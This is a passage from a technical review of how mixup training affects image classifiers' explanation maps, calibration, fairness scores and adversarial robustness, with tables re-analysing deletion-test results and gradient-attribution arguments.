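which the paper reports as a percentage. The subtraction is meant to make different networks comparable. A network that copes well with missing patches keeps its output high whatever the map says, so without the subtraction its map would look more faithful than it is.

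| Average over five attribution methods | Ordinary | Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ranked deletion | 57.40 | 44.51 |
| CIFAR-10, random deletion | 29.87 | 32.36 |
| CIFAR-10, difference | 27.53 | 12.15 |
| ImageNet, ranked deletion | 68.14 | 68.45 |
| ImageNet, random deletion | 16.00 | 18.69 |
| ImageNet, difference | 52.13 | 49.76 |

The paper prints 63.14 instead of 68.14 for ordinary training on ImageNet. This must be an error, because the five scores behind it average 68.14, and only that number is consistent with the final difference of 52.13. The mistake affects the argument, because the paper describes mixup as clearly ahead before the subtraction when the two networks are nearly tied.

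The wrong number also makes the subtraction look more necessary than it is. Across the six ImageNet networks, the paper reports a correlation of 0.87 between the scores for ranked and random deletion, but the correlation is 0.75 with the right average.

On CIFAR-10, all five attribution methods had lower scores with mixup, and Grad-CAM's fell from 27.87 to 7.42. Most of the average loss was already there before the subtraction. On ImageNet, the loss appears only after the subtraction, because the mixup network coped better with random deletion. The individual methods also disagree there:

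| Attribution method, ImageNet | Difference, ordinary | Difference, mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 57.55 | 56.09 |
| IBA | 58.75 | 58.27 |
| SmoothGrad | 53.38 | 54.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 44.35 | 40.63 |
| Guided backpropagation | 46.60 | 39.33 |

Without guided backpropagation, the average falls only from 53.5 to 52.4. The paper reports that mixup's overall drop in score on ImageNet is statistically significant, but the test reflects variation between images, so it can't show how much the score would change if someone trained the same network again.

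Subtracting the random curve lowers the maximum possible score for a network whose output stays high under random deletion, because the output can't exceed 100%. As a share of that maximum, the ImageNet scores are almost the same, at 62% for ordinary training and 61% for mixup. On CIFAR-10 they are 39% and 18%, so mixup still scores lower there.

The score also depends on how widely the evidence a network uses is spread over the image. Suppose two networks both have perfectly faithful maps, but one relies on a single patch out of 100 and the other relies equally on all of them. The first network's output stays at 100% until the last patch is deleted, whereas it averages about 50% under random deletion, so its score is about 50. The second network's output falls steadily in any deletion order, so its score is zero.

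Mixup may spread the evidence in this way. *FMix* used Grad-CAM to measure how much a network's early features contribute to its decisions. The score was 162 with mixup, 146 with ordinary training and 131 with CutMix. If drawing on more features also means using more of the image, a mixup network would get a lower deletion score even with a perfect map.

Won and colleagues found similar declines in vision transformers trained with TokenMixup, a variant designed for them. The average deletion score fell from 34.3 to between 31.2 and 33.5, depending on the version. In the version with the clearest pattern, the score fell from 33.7 to 25.3 for Grad-CAM and changed by at most about one point for the other three methods. The TokenMixup networks also trained for 30 more epochs than the ordinary one, so mixing wasn't the only difference.

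### Mixing the images or mixing the labels

To find the cause, Won and colleagues tested mixup's two parts, image mixing and label mixing, separately. To test label mixing alone, they took the image that would have had the larger share in the blend, left it unmixed, and gave it the blend's soft label.

| Training | Deletion score, CIFAR-10 | Deletion score, ImageNet | Share in box, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
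| Ordinary | 27.53 | 52.13 | 0.559 |
| Image mixing only | 18.95 | 51.11 | 0.534 |
| Label mixing only | 13.43 | 45.66 | 0.506 |
| Mixup | 12.15 | 49.76 | 0.489 |

Label mixing alone did more harm than image mixing alone on all three measures. It lowered the deletion score by 14.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.5 on ImageNet, compared with 8.6 and 1.0 for image mixing.

The researchers had expected mixing only the images or only the labels to do worse than full mixup, because each breaks the match between image and label. On CIFAR-10, both did slightly or clearly better than full mixup. On ImageNet, mixing only the labels did worse, as expected, so blending the images as well made up for some of the harm. Wang, Li and colleagues found the same pattern for calibration, where soft labels did less damage when they matched a blended image.

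Guided backpropagation again exaggerates the differences in the box test. Without it, the shares are 0.536 for ordinary training, 0.520 for image mixing, and 0.511 for both label mixing and full mixup. Label mixing still does slightly more harm than image mixing.

Won and colleagues suggest mixing only the images when explanations matter, as in medicine. This would lose most of the accuracy gain and the calibration benefit, which depend on mixing the labels too.

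### How much comes from lower confidence

Mixup usually lowers confidence, which can reduce the deletion score even if the maps are equally good. Suppose an ordinary network starts at 100% confidence and a mixup network at 80%. Both keep an average of 60% of their starting confidence under ranked deletion and 30% under random deletion. The ordinary network scores 60 − 30 = 30, while the mixup network scores 48 − 24 = 24.

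Dividing each curve by its starting value would remove this difference. The first version of the paper describes the plotted outputs as normalized to a scale from 0 to 1, but it's unclear whether that means this division. The formula in the second version subtracts the outputs directly, without this division.

Won and colleagues trained networks on unmixed images with label-smoothing strengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The average deletion score on CIFAR-10 fell from 27.5 to 22.4, 17.3 and 11.6 as the smoothing increased. They read this as evidence that softer labels make explanations less faithful.

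But suppose smoothing only makes the network less confident, changing every output from $p$ to $(1-s)p + s/C$, where $s$ is the smoothing strength and $C$ is the number of classes. The constant $s/C$ cancels in the subtraction, so the deletion score shrinks by exactly the factor $1-s$. At a strength of 0.5, each score should be half as high as without smoothing:

| Attribution method, CIFAR-10 | No smoothing | Half of that | Measured at 0.5 |
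|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 27.9 | 13.9 | 0.1 |
| IBA | 20.2 | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 32.4 | 16.2 | 18.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 32.0 | 16.0 | 17.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 25.2 | 12.6 | 14.1 |

For the last three methods, lower confidence alone can explain the whole drop. The calculation also predicts their scores to within 0.6 points at a strength of 0.1. These results therefore don't show that smoothing made those maps less faithful.

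The scores for Grad-CAM and IBA fell more than the calculation predicts. Grad-CAM's fell almost to zero, so its ranking of the patches was hardly better than a random one. Both methods use features inside the network, where soft labels may have a stronger effect, but Won and colleagues leave the reason open.

On ImageNet, label smoothing of 0.5 lowered the average score from 52.1 to 39.5, a much smaller drop than the predicted halving, so this result gives no sign that the maps became less faithful. The prediction is less reliable here, though, because the test images may all have had a confidence above 0.6, which is higher than training on the smoothed labels encourages.

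Lower confidence could also explain mixup's entire deficit on ImageNet, where it scored 4.5% lower than ordinary training. A drop in confidence from 90% to 86% would lower the score by about as much.

Underconfidence can't explain most of the 56% drop in the CIFAR-10 score. In the calibration experiments on that dataset, mixup networks were underconfident by only about ten points. Mixing images alone also lowered the score by about a third, even though it kept hard labels. The rest of the drop must come from less faithful maps, from evidence spread more widely over the image, or from both.

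Won and colleagues also tried to improve the maps by training mixup networks for ten more epochs to increase the deletion score, computed with Grad-CAM. The average score on CIFAR-10 rose from 12.2 to 18.3, still far below the 27.5 from ordinary training. Scores also improved for the four attribution methods that this training hadn't used. But training for a higher score can raise it without making the maps more useful, so an independent test would be better evidence.

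### A test with known answers

Nobody knows exactly which pixels of a photograph a network should use. Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021) avoided this problem in *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods* by using synthetic genomic data. Researchers decide which parts of a synthetic DNA sequence determine its label, so they can check directly whether a map highlights the right ones.

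In one comparison of regularization methods, manifold mixup, which blends hidden features, could give both accurate predictions and good explanation maps. But well-tuned conventional regularization did about as well, so the result doesn't show that mixing has any special benefit for explanations.

Under the single-mechanism view, mixup should make plain input gradients less noisy. This experiment tests that prediction more directly than the ImageNet tests do, because Labelson and colleagues evaluated saliency maps based on plain gradients. Won and colleagues didn't include plain gradients among their five methods. The closest method they used, SmoothGrad, already removes noise, which may leave little for mixup to improve.

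Won and colleagues didn't measure stability either, which is how little a map changes when the input changes slightly. A training method can improve one quality of a map and harm another. For example, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training made maps sparser but could make them less stable by one measure.

Labelson and colleagues also found that better predictions on test data didn't imply better maps. Someone who chooses mixup or a value of α for its accuracy therefore has to test the explanations separately, ideally on data where the correct explanation is known.

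## How far does evidence for one claim support another?

Evidence for one of mixup's benefits is usually weak evidence for the others. In one set of experiments, mixup roughly halved networks' calibration error but made adversarial attacks slightly more successful. The best-supported link between two of the claims is that more robust networks have better gradient maps, but the evidence for it comes from studies of adversarial training that didn't test mixup.

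### Four ways to share evidence

Two findings can share a proposed mechanism, networks and datasets, part of a measure, or authors. A shared mechanism would help most, because evidence for it would support both findings. Shared data, measures and authors can make the evidence less independent than it looks, although testing two effects on the same networks is also the most direct way to see whether they occur together.

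Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for mixup's effects. In the main robustness theory, mixup acts as a penalty on the model's slope. The calibration theory of Zhang and colleagues concerns a classifier whose weights are too large because the data have many features. Fisher and colleagues attribute better calibration purely to the geometry of the network's last layer. *FMix* argues that mixup stops networks from learning details specific to single images. Its evidence comes from autoencoders, networks that compress images and reconstruct them. Training on blended images reduced the information that the compressed versions held about real CIFAR-10 images from 78.1 to 70.4, while CutMix raised it to 83.2.

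In the model behind the calibration theory, better calibration brings no gain in robustness. Mixup shortens the weight vector $\hat\theta$ but barely changes its direction. The distance from an input $x$ to the decision boundary is

$$\frac{|\hat\theta^{\top}x|}{\lVert\hat\theta\rVert},$$

and shortening $\hat\theta$ reduces the top and bottom by the same factor. An attacker therefore needs just as large a change as before. As in the example with four points, a map of the features' relative importance also stays the same.

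Most tests of robustness, calibration and explanations use image benchmarks, especially CIFAR and ImageNet, and often the same few kinds of residual network, so a peculiarity of these could affect all three sets of results. The main fairness tests use census tables, which makes them more independent but also harder to compare with the rest. The income task in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* has 11 input features, including occupation, with 531 categories, and place of birth, with 223. Blending two such records can produce an occupation that no real person has, such as 70% nurse and 30% carpenter, whereas a blend of two photographs still looks like a double exposure.

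Linjun Zhang, Zhun Deng, Kenji Kawaguchi and James Zou wrote both the main calibration theory and, with Amirata Ghorbani, the main robustness theory. Zhang and Zou also worked on LISA, which mixes selected pairs. The two theories therefore don't come from independent groups, though this doesn't weaken the proofs, which anyone can check. Park and colleagues argue separately, also from theory, that mixing can improve adversarial robustness, but two of the three authors had helped develop CutMix.

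Several studies measured robustness and calibration together, including the RegMixup study by Pinto and colleagues. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) did so while comparing eight training methods on five safety measures. *Mixup Augmentation with Multiple Interpolations* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) did so for a variant that makes several blends from each pair of examples.

The table applies the four kinds of overlap to each pair of claims. Where it lists no cited study, others may exist.

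| Claims | Proposed common mechanism | Usual data | Overlap in measures | Shared authors, main studies | Both effects measured on the same networks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and calibration | Gentler slopes, with soft labels | Images for both | Calibration on shifted images | Four, in the main theories | Yes: Pinto and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues, Shen and colleagues |
| Robustness and fairness | By analogy only | Images; census tables | Worst-group accuracy under shift | Two, through LISA | Partly: Yao and colleagues for groups under shift, Zhong and Tandon for classes under attack |
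| Robustness and explanations | Smaller, steadier gradients | Images for both | Deletion tests | None | Partly: Won and colleagues, for missing patches but not attacks |
| Calibration and fairness | Lower confidence | Images and text; census tables | Multicalibration | None | Yes, but in one combined measure: *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* |
| Calibration and explanations | Soft labels, which may help one and harm the other | Images for both | Lower confidence reduces deletion scores | None | No cited study |
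| Fairness and explanations | None | Census tables; images | None | None | No cited study |

### Robustness and calibration on the same networks

The results from Hendrycks and colleagues show how far the two can diverge. They used a 20-step PGD attack with perturbations limited to 2/255, a quarter of the usual size. Their measure of calibration error weights large gaps between confidence and accuracy more heavily than ECE does. All figures are percentages.

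| Measure | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, mixup | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 22.7 | 12.1 | 31.2 | 13.0 |
| Error under attack | 91.3 | 93.3 | 96.5 | 97.4 |
| Error on corrupted images | 26.4 | 21.0 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| AUROC, unfamiliar images | 91.9 | 88.2 | 77.7 | 71.7 |

(Another table in the paper gives 96.8 instead of 96.5 for ordinary training under attack, which doesn't change the direction of the result.) On CIFAR-100, mixup ranked second of the eight methods for calibration, sixth under attack and last at detecting unfamiliar images. Mixup therefore improved both calibration and resistance to corruption, but not resistance to attacks.

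Better calibration doesn't always come with better robustness to corrupted images. On CIFAR-100, CutMix lowered the calibration error from 31.2% to 29.3% but raised the error on corrupted images from 50.0% to 51.5%.

These tradeoffs are avoidable. PixMix, which the paper introduces, improved every measure in the table on both datasets. It combines training images with fractals and other complex pictures and keeps the original hard label. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the calibration error to 8.1%, so a method can greatly improve calibration without soft labels.

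Shen and colleagues report that their variant improves both robustness and calibration over other forms of mixup. Both gains could come from one mechanism, but they could also come from less noisy training steps, because the variant uses several blends per pair. Measuring both effects on the same networks shows whether they occur together, but separating their causes requires a further experiment, such as switching off label mixing.

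### A fairness score that is partly a calibration score

Multicalibration requires calibration within every group, so a general improvement in calibration can look like an improvement in fairness. Suppose a model gives everyone in two equally large groups a score of 0.9, but the true rates are 0.8 in group A and 0.7 in group B. Lowering every score to 0.8 has these effects:

| | Everyone scores 0.9 | Everyone scores 0.8 |
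|---|---|---|
| Calibration gap, both groups together | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Calibration gap, group A | 0.10 | 0 |
| Calibration gap, group B | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference between the groups' gaps | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The worst group's violation halves, but the model still treats the groups identically and overestimates group B by 0.10 more than group A. Temperature scaling with a temperature of about 1.6 would have the same effect without using group information.

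If a model is multicalibrated for non-overlapping groups that together cover everyone, it is also calibrated overall. Within any score interval, the overall calibration gap is a weighted average of the groups' gaps, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

Every method tested in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* lowered balanced accuracy on average, by up to 1.25%. Any positive summary score in that paper must therefore come from the half of the score that measures multicalibration.

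With all groups included, adjusting each score interval in a group separately raised the summary score substantially. A simpler correction, which shifts all the scores in a group by the same amount, lowered the summary score by 0.5 on employment and barely changed it on income. The summary score therefore depends heavily on whether predictions are right at each level of confidence, which calibration tests also measure.

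The paper also cites a 2024 comparison by Hansen and colleagues, in which standard calibration methods sometimes did nearly as well as corrections designed for multicalibration. None of the 13 methods in the mixup study was ordinary training with temperature scaling, so part of plain mixup's fairness gain could come from its already known improvement in calibration.

Demographic parity can also reflect confidence when it compares average scores, as Chuang and Mroueh's version does. If a model becomes less confident and every score moves a fifth of the way toward 0.5, the gap between two groups' averages shrinks by a fifth, even though every decision made at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same.

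### From robustness to explanations

The argument that robustness improves explanations starts from the observation that adversarially trained networks often have gradients that look cleaner and follow the shapes in an image more closely. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, tested whether these gradients are also more informative about what the networks use.

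They trained networks on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks of increasing strength and ranked the pixels of each image by the gradient of the loss. They then replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels with a constant value, trained new networks on the altered images and measured their accuracy. Removing the highest-ranked pixels should lower accuracy a lot, and removing the lowest-ranked ones only a little. They used a random ranking as the baseline.

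Networks trained against stronger attacks generally had better pixel rankings. The exception was the plain gradient in networks trained against attacks limited by Euclidean distance, when tested by removing the lowest-ranked pixels. Networks with better rankings were usually less accurate on unaltered images.

In March 2026, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* examined more qualities of the maps. The table shows its CIFAR-10 results for plain gradients. The Gini index is higher when a map concentrates on fewer pixels. Relative output stability measures how much a slight change in the input changes the map, compared with how much it changes the network's output. Lower values are better.

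| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unaltered images | 90.9% | 80.5% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 4.8% | 54.3% |
| Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 |
| Faithfulness, by pixel removal | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser but less stable relative to the output. However, the maps themselves changed less when the researchers added noise to the image. Both results can hold because the relative score divides the change in the map by the change in the output, so robustness can worsen the score by making the output change less. For example, if noise changes a map by 10% and the output by 5%, the ratio is 2. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 6% and 2%, the map is more stable but the ratio rises to 3.

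The faithfulness gain is small, and plain gradients showed no gain on the paper's other two datasets. People still preferred the new maps. Among 65 graduate students, the average trust rating rose from 2.0 to 3.1 on a five-point scale. These ratings are evidence about how convincing the maps are, not whether they are correct.

A test with known answers gives stronger support. *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis* (Sadria, Layton and Bader, 2023) simulated gene activity in 2,700 cells of nine types, with 65 key genes chosen in advance. After adversarial training, explanation methods found more of the key genes for most cell types.

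None of these three studies tested mixup. Their results would apply to mixup only if it changed networks the way adversarial training does, and the evidence is against that. In *FMix*, mixup made CIFAR-10 networks more resistant to random noise and to DeepFool, an attack that searches for a small change that moves an image across the decision boundary. But it did not generally help when an image had to survive every attack in the test.

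Kim and colleagues' proposed explanation also fits mixup poorly. They conjecture that the decision boundaries of ordinary networks are tilted along directions in which the data hardly vary, and that adversarial training removes this tilt, which moves the gradients closer to realistic changes in the image. Mixup's main penalty on slope is weakest in those directions. If the data have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the penalty weights the squared slopes by roughly 1 and 0.01, whereas an attack that can go in any direction weights them equally. If the conjecture is right, there is little reason to expect mixup to remove the tilt.

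### The same probabilities with different gradients

Even perfect calibration can't guarantee a good gradient map if the map comes from a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed this with a short argument. Take a network with logits $f_1(x), \ldots, f_C(x)$ and add the same function of the input, $g(x)$, to all of them. The probability of class $i$ becomes

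$$\tilde p_i = \frac{e^{f_i+g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j+g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{f_i}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{f_j}} = p_i.$$

The factor $e^{g}$ cancels, so every probability stays the same for every input. The gradient of each logit, however, becomes

$$\nabla \tilde f_i = \nabla f_i + \nabla g.$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, the "cat" logit is $3x_1$ and the "dog" logit is 0. The gradient of the cat logit is (3, 0), which correctly shows that only the first pixel matters. Adding $5x_2$ to both logits changes this gradient to (3, 5), so the second pixel looks more important than the first, although it has no effect on the probabilities. Adding $-3x_1$ to both instead would make the cat logit's gradient zero everywhere and leave the gradient map blank.

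The gradient of the loss doesn't have this problem. For class $i$ it is

$$\nabla \tilde\ell_i = -(\nabla f_i + \nabla g) + \sum_j p_j(\nabla f_j + \nabla g) = \nabla \ell_i,$$

because the probabilities add up to 1 and the two $\nabla g$ terms cancel. FGSM and PGD use this gradient, so they produce the same adversarial examples for both networks. The networks also have the same accuracy, calibration and scores on every fairness measure that uses only their predictions. None of these results can therefore guarantee that a logit-gradient map is informative.

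Mixup's loss also depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both networks and does not favor the one with the better map.

Loss gradients can also be misleading because, as Srinivas and Fleuret point out, adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss barely changes its value but can change its slope greatly. For a model with a single input $x$, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ changes the loss by at most 0.001 and the slope by up to 10.

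These derivations show only that a misleading $g$ is possible. They give no reason to think that an ordinary or mixup-trained network contains one. In practice, the logit gradients of trained networks tend to have a clear structure and often highlight pixels that matter, a puzzle that Srinivas and Fleuret set out to explain.

They suggest that the logits also carry information about what images of each class look like. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100 to strengthen or weaken that information. Strengthening it gave better gradient maps, and weakening it gave worse ones. A penalty on the size of the gradient also improved the maps. This last result is the most favorable indirect evidence for mixup, but that penalty applies equally in all directions, whereas mixup's penalty depends on how the data vary and fades as the network becomes confident.

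### Faithfulness or tolerance of missing pixels?

Evidence about robustness and explanations also overlaps in deletion tests, because the scores depend on both how faithful an explanation is and how well the model tolerates missing pixels. Won and colleagues corrected for random deletion, but this doesn't fully separate the two. On ImageNet, mixup made the model more robust to occlusion, and the correction turned that gain into a loss in measured faithfulness.

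Srinivas and Fleuret faced the same problem. When each network classified its own altered images, they couldn't fully separate better maps from greater robustness. They therefore ran a second test that used each of the four networks' gradients to rank the pixels but had a single ordinary network classify all the altered images, so differences in the networks' robustness could no longer affect the result. The networks trained for better gradients still did best, and their maps predicted the ordinary network's behavior better than its own gradients did.

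That result also shows the limits of the test, because a map that describes another network better than that network's own gradients do may just mark pixels that are useful to most classifiers. The retraining test of Kim and colleagues has a similar weakness, because a newly trained network may rely on different pixels from the original. Both tests remove the original network's tolerance of missing pixels from the comparison, but they measure something slightly different from how faithfully a map describes that network.
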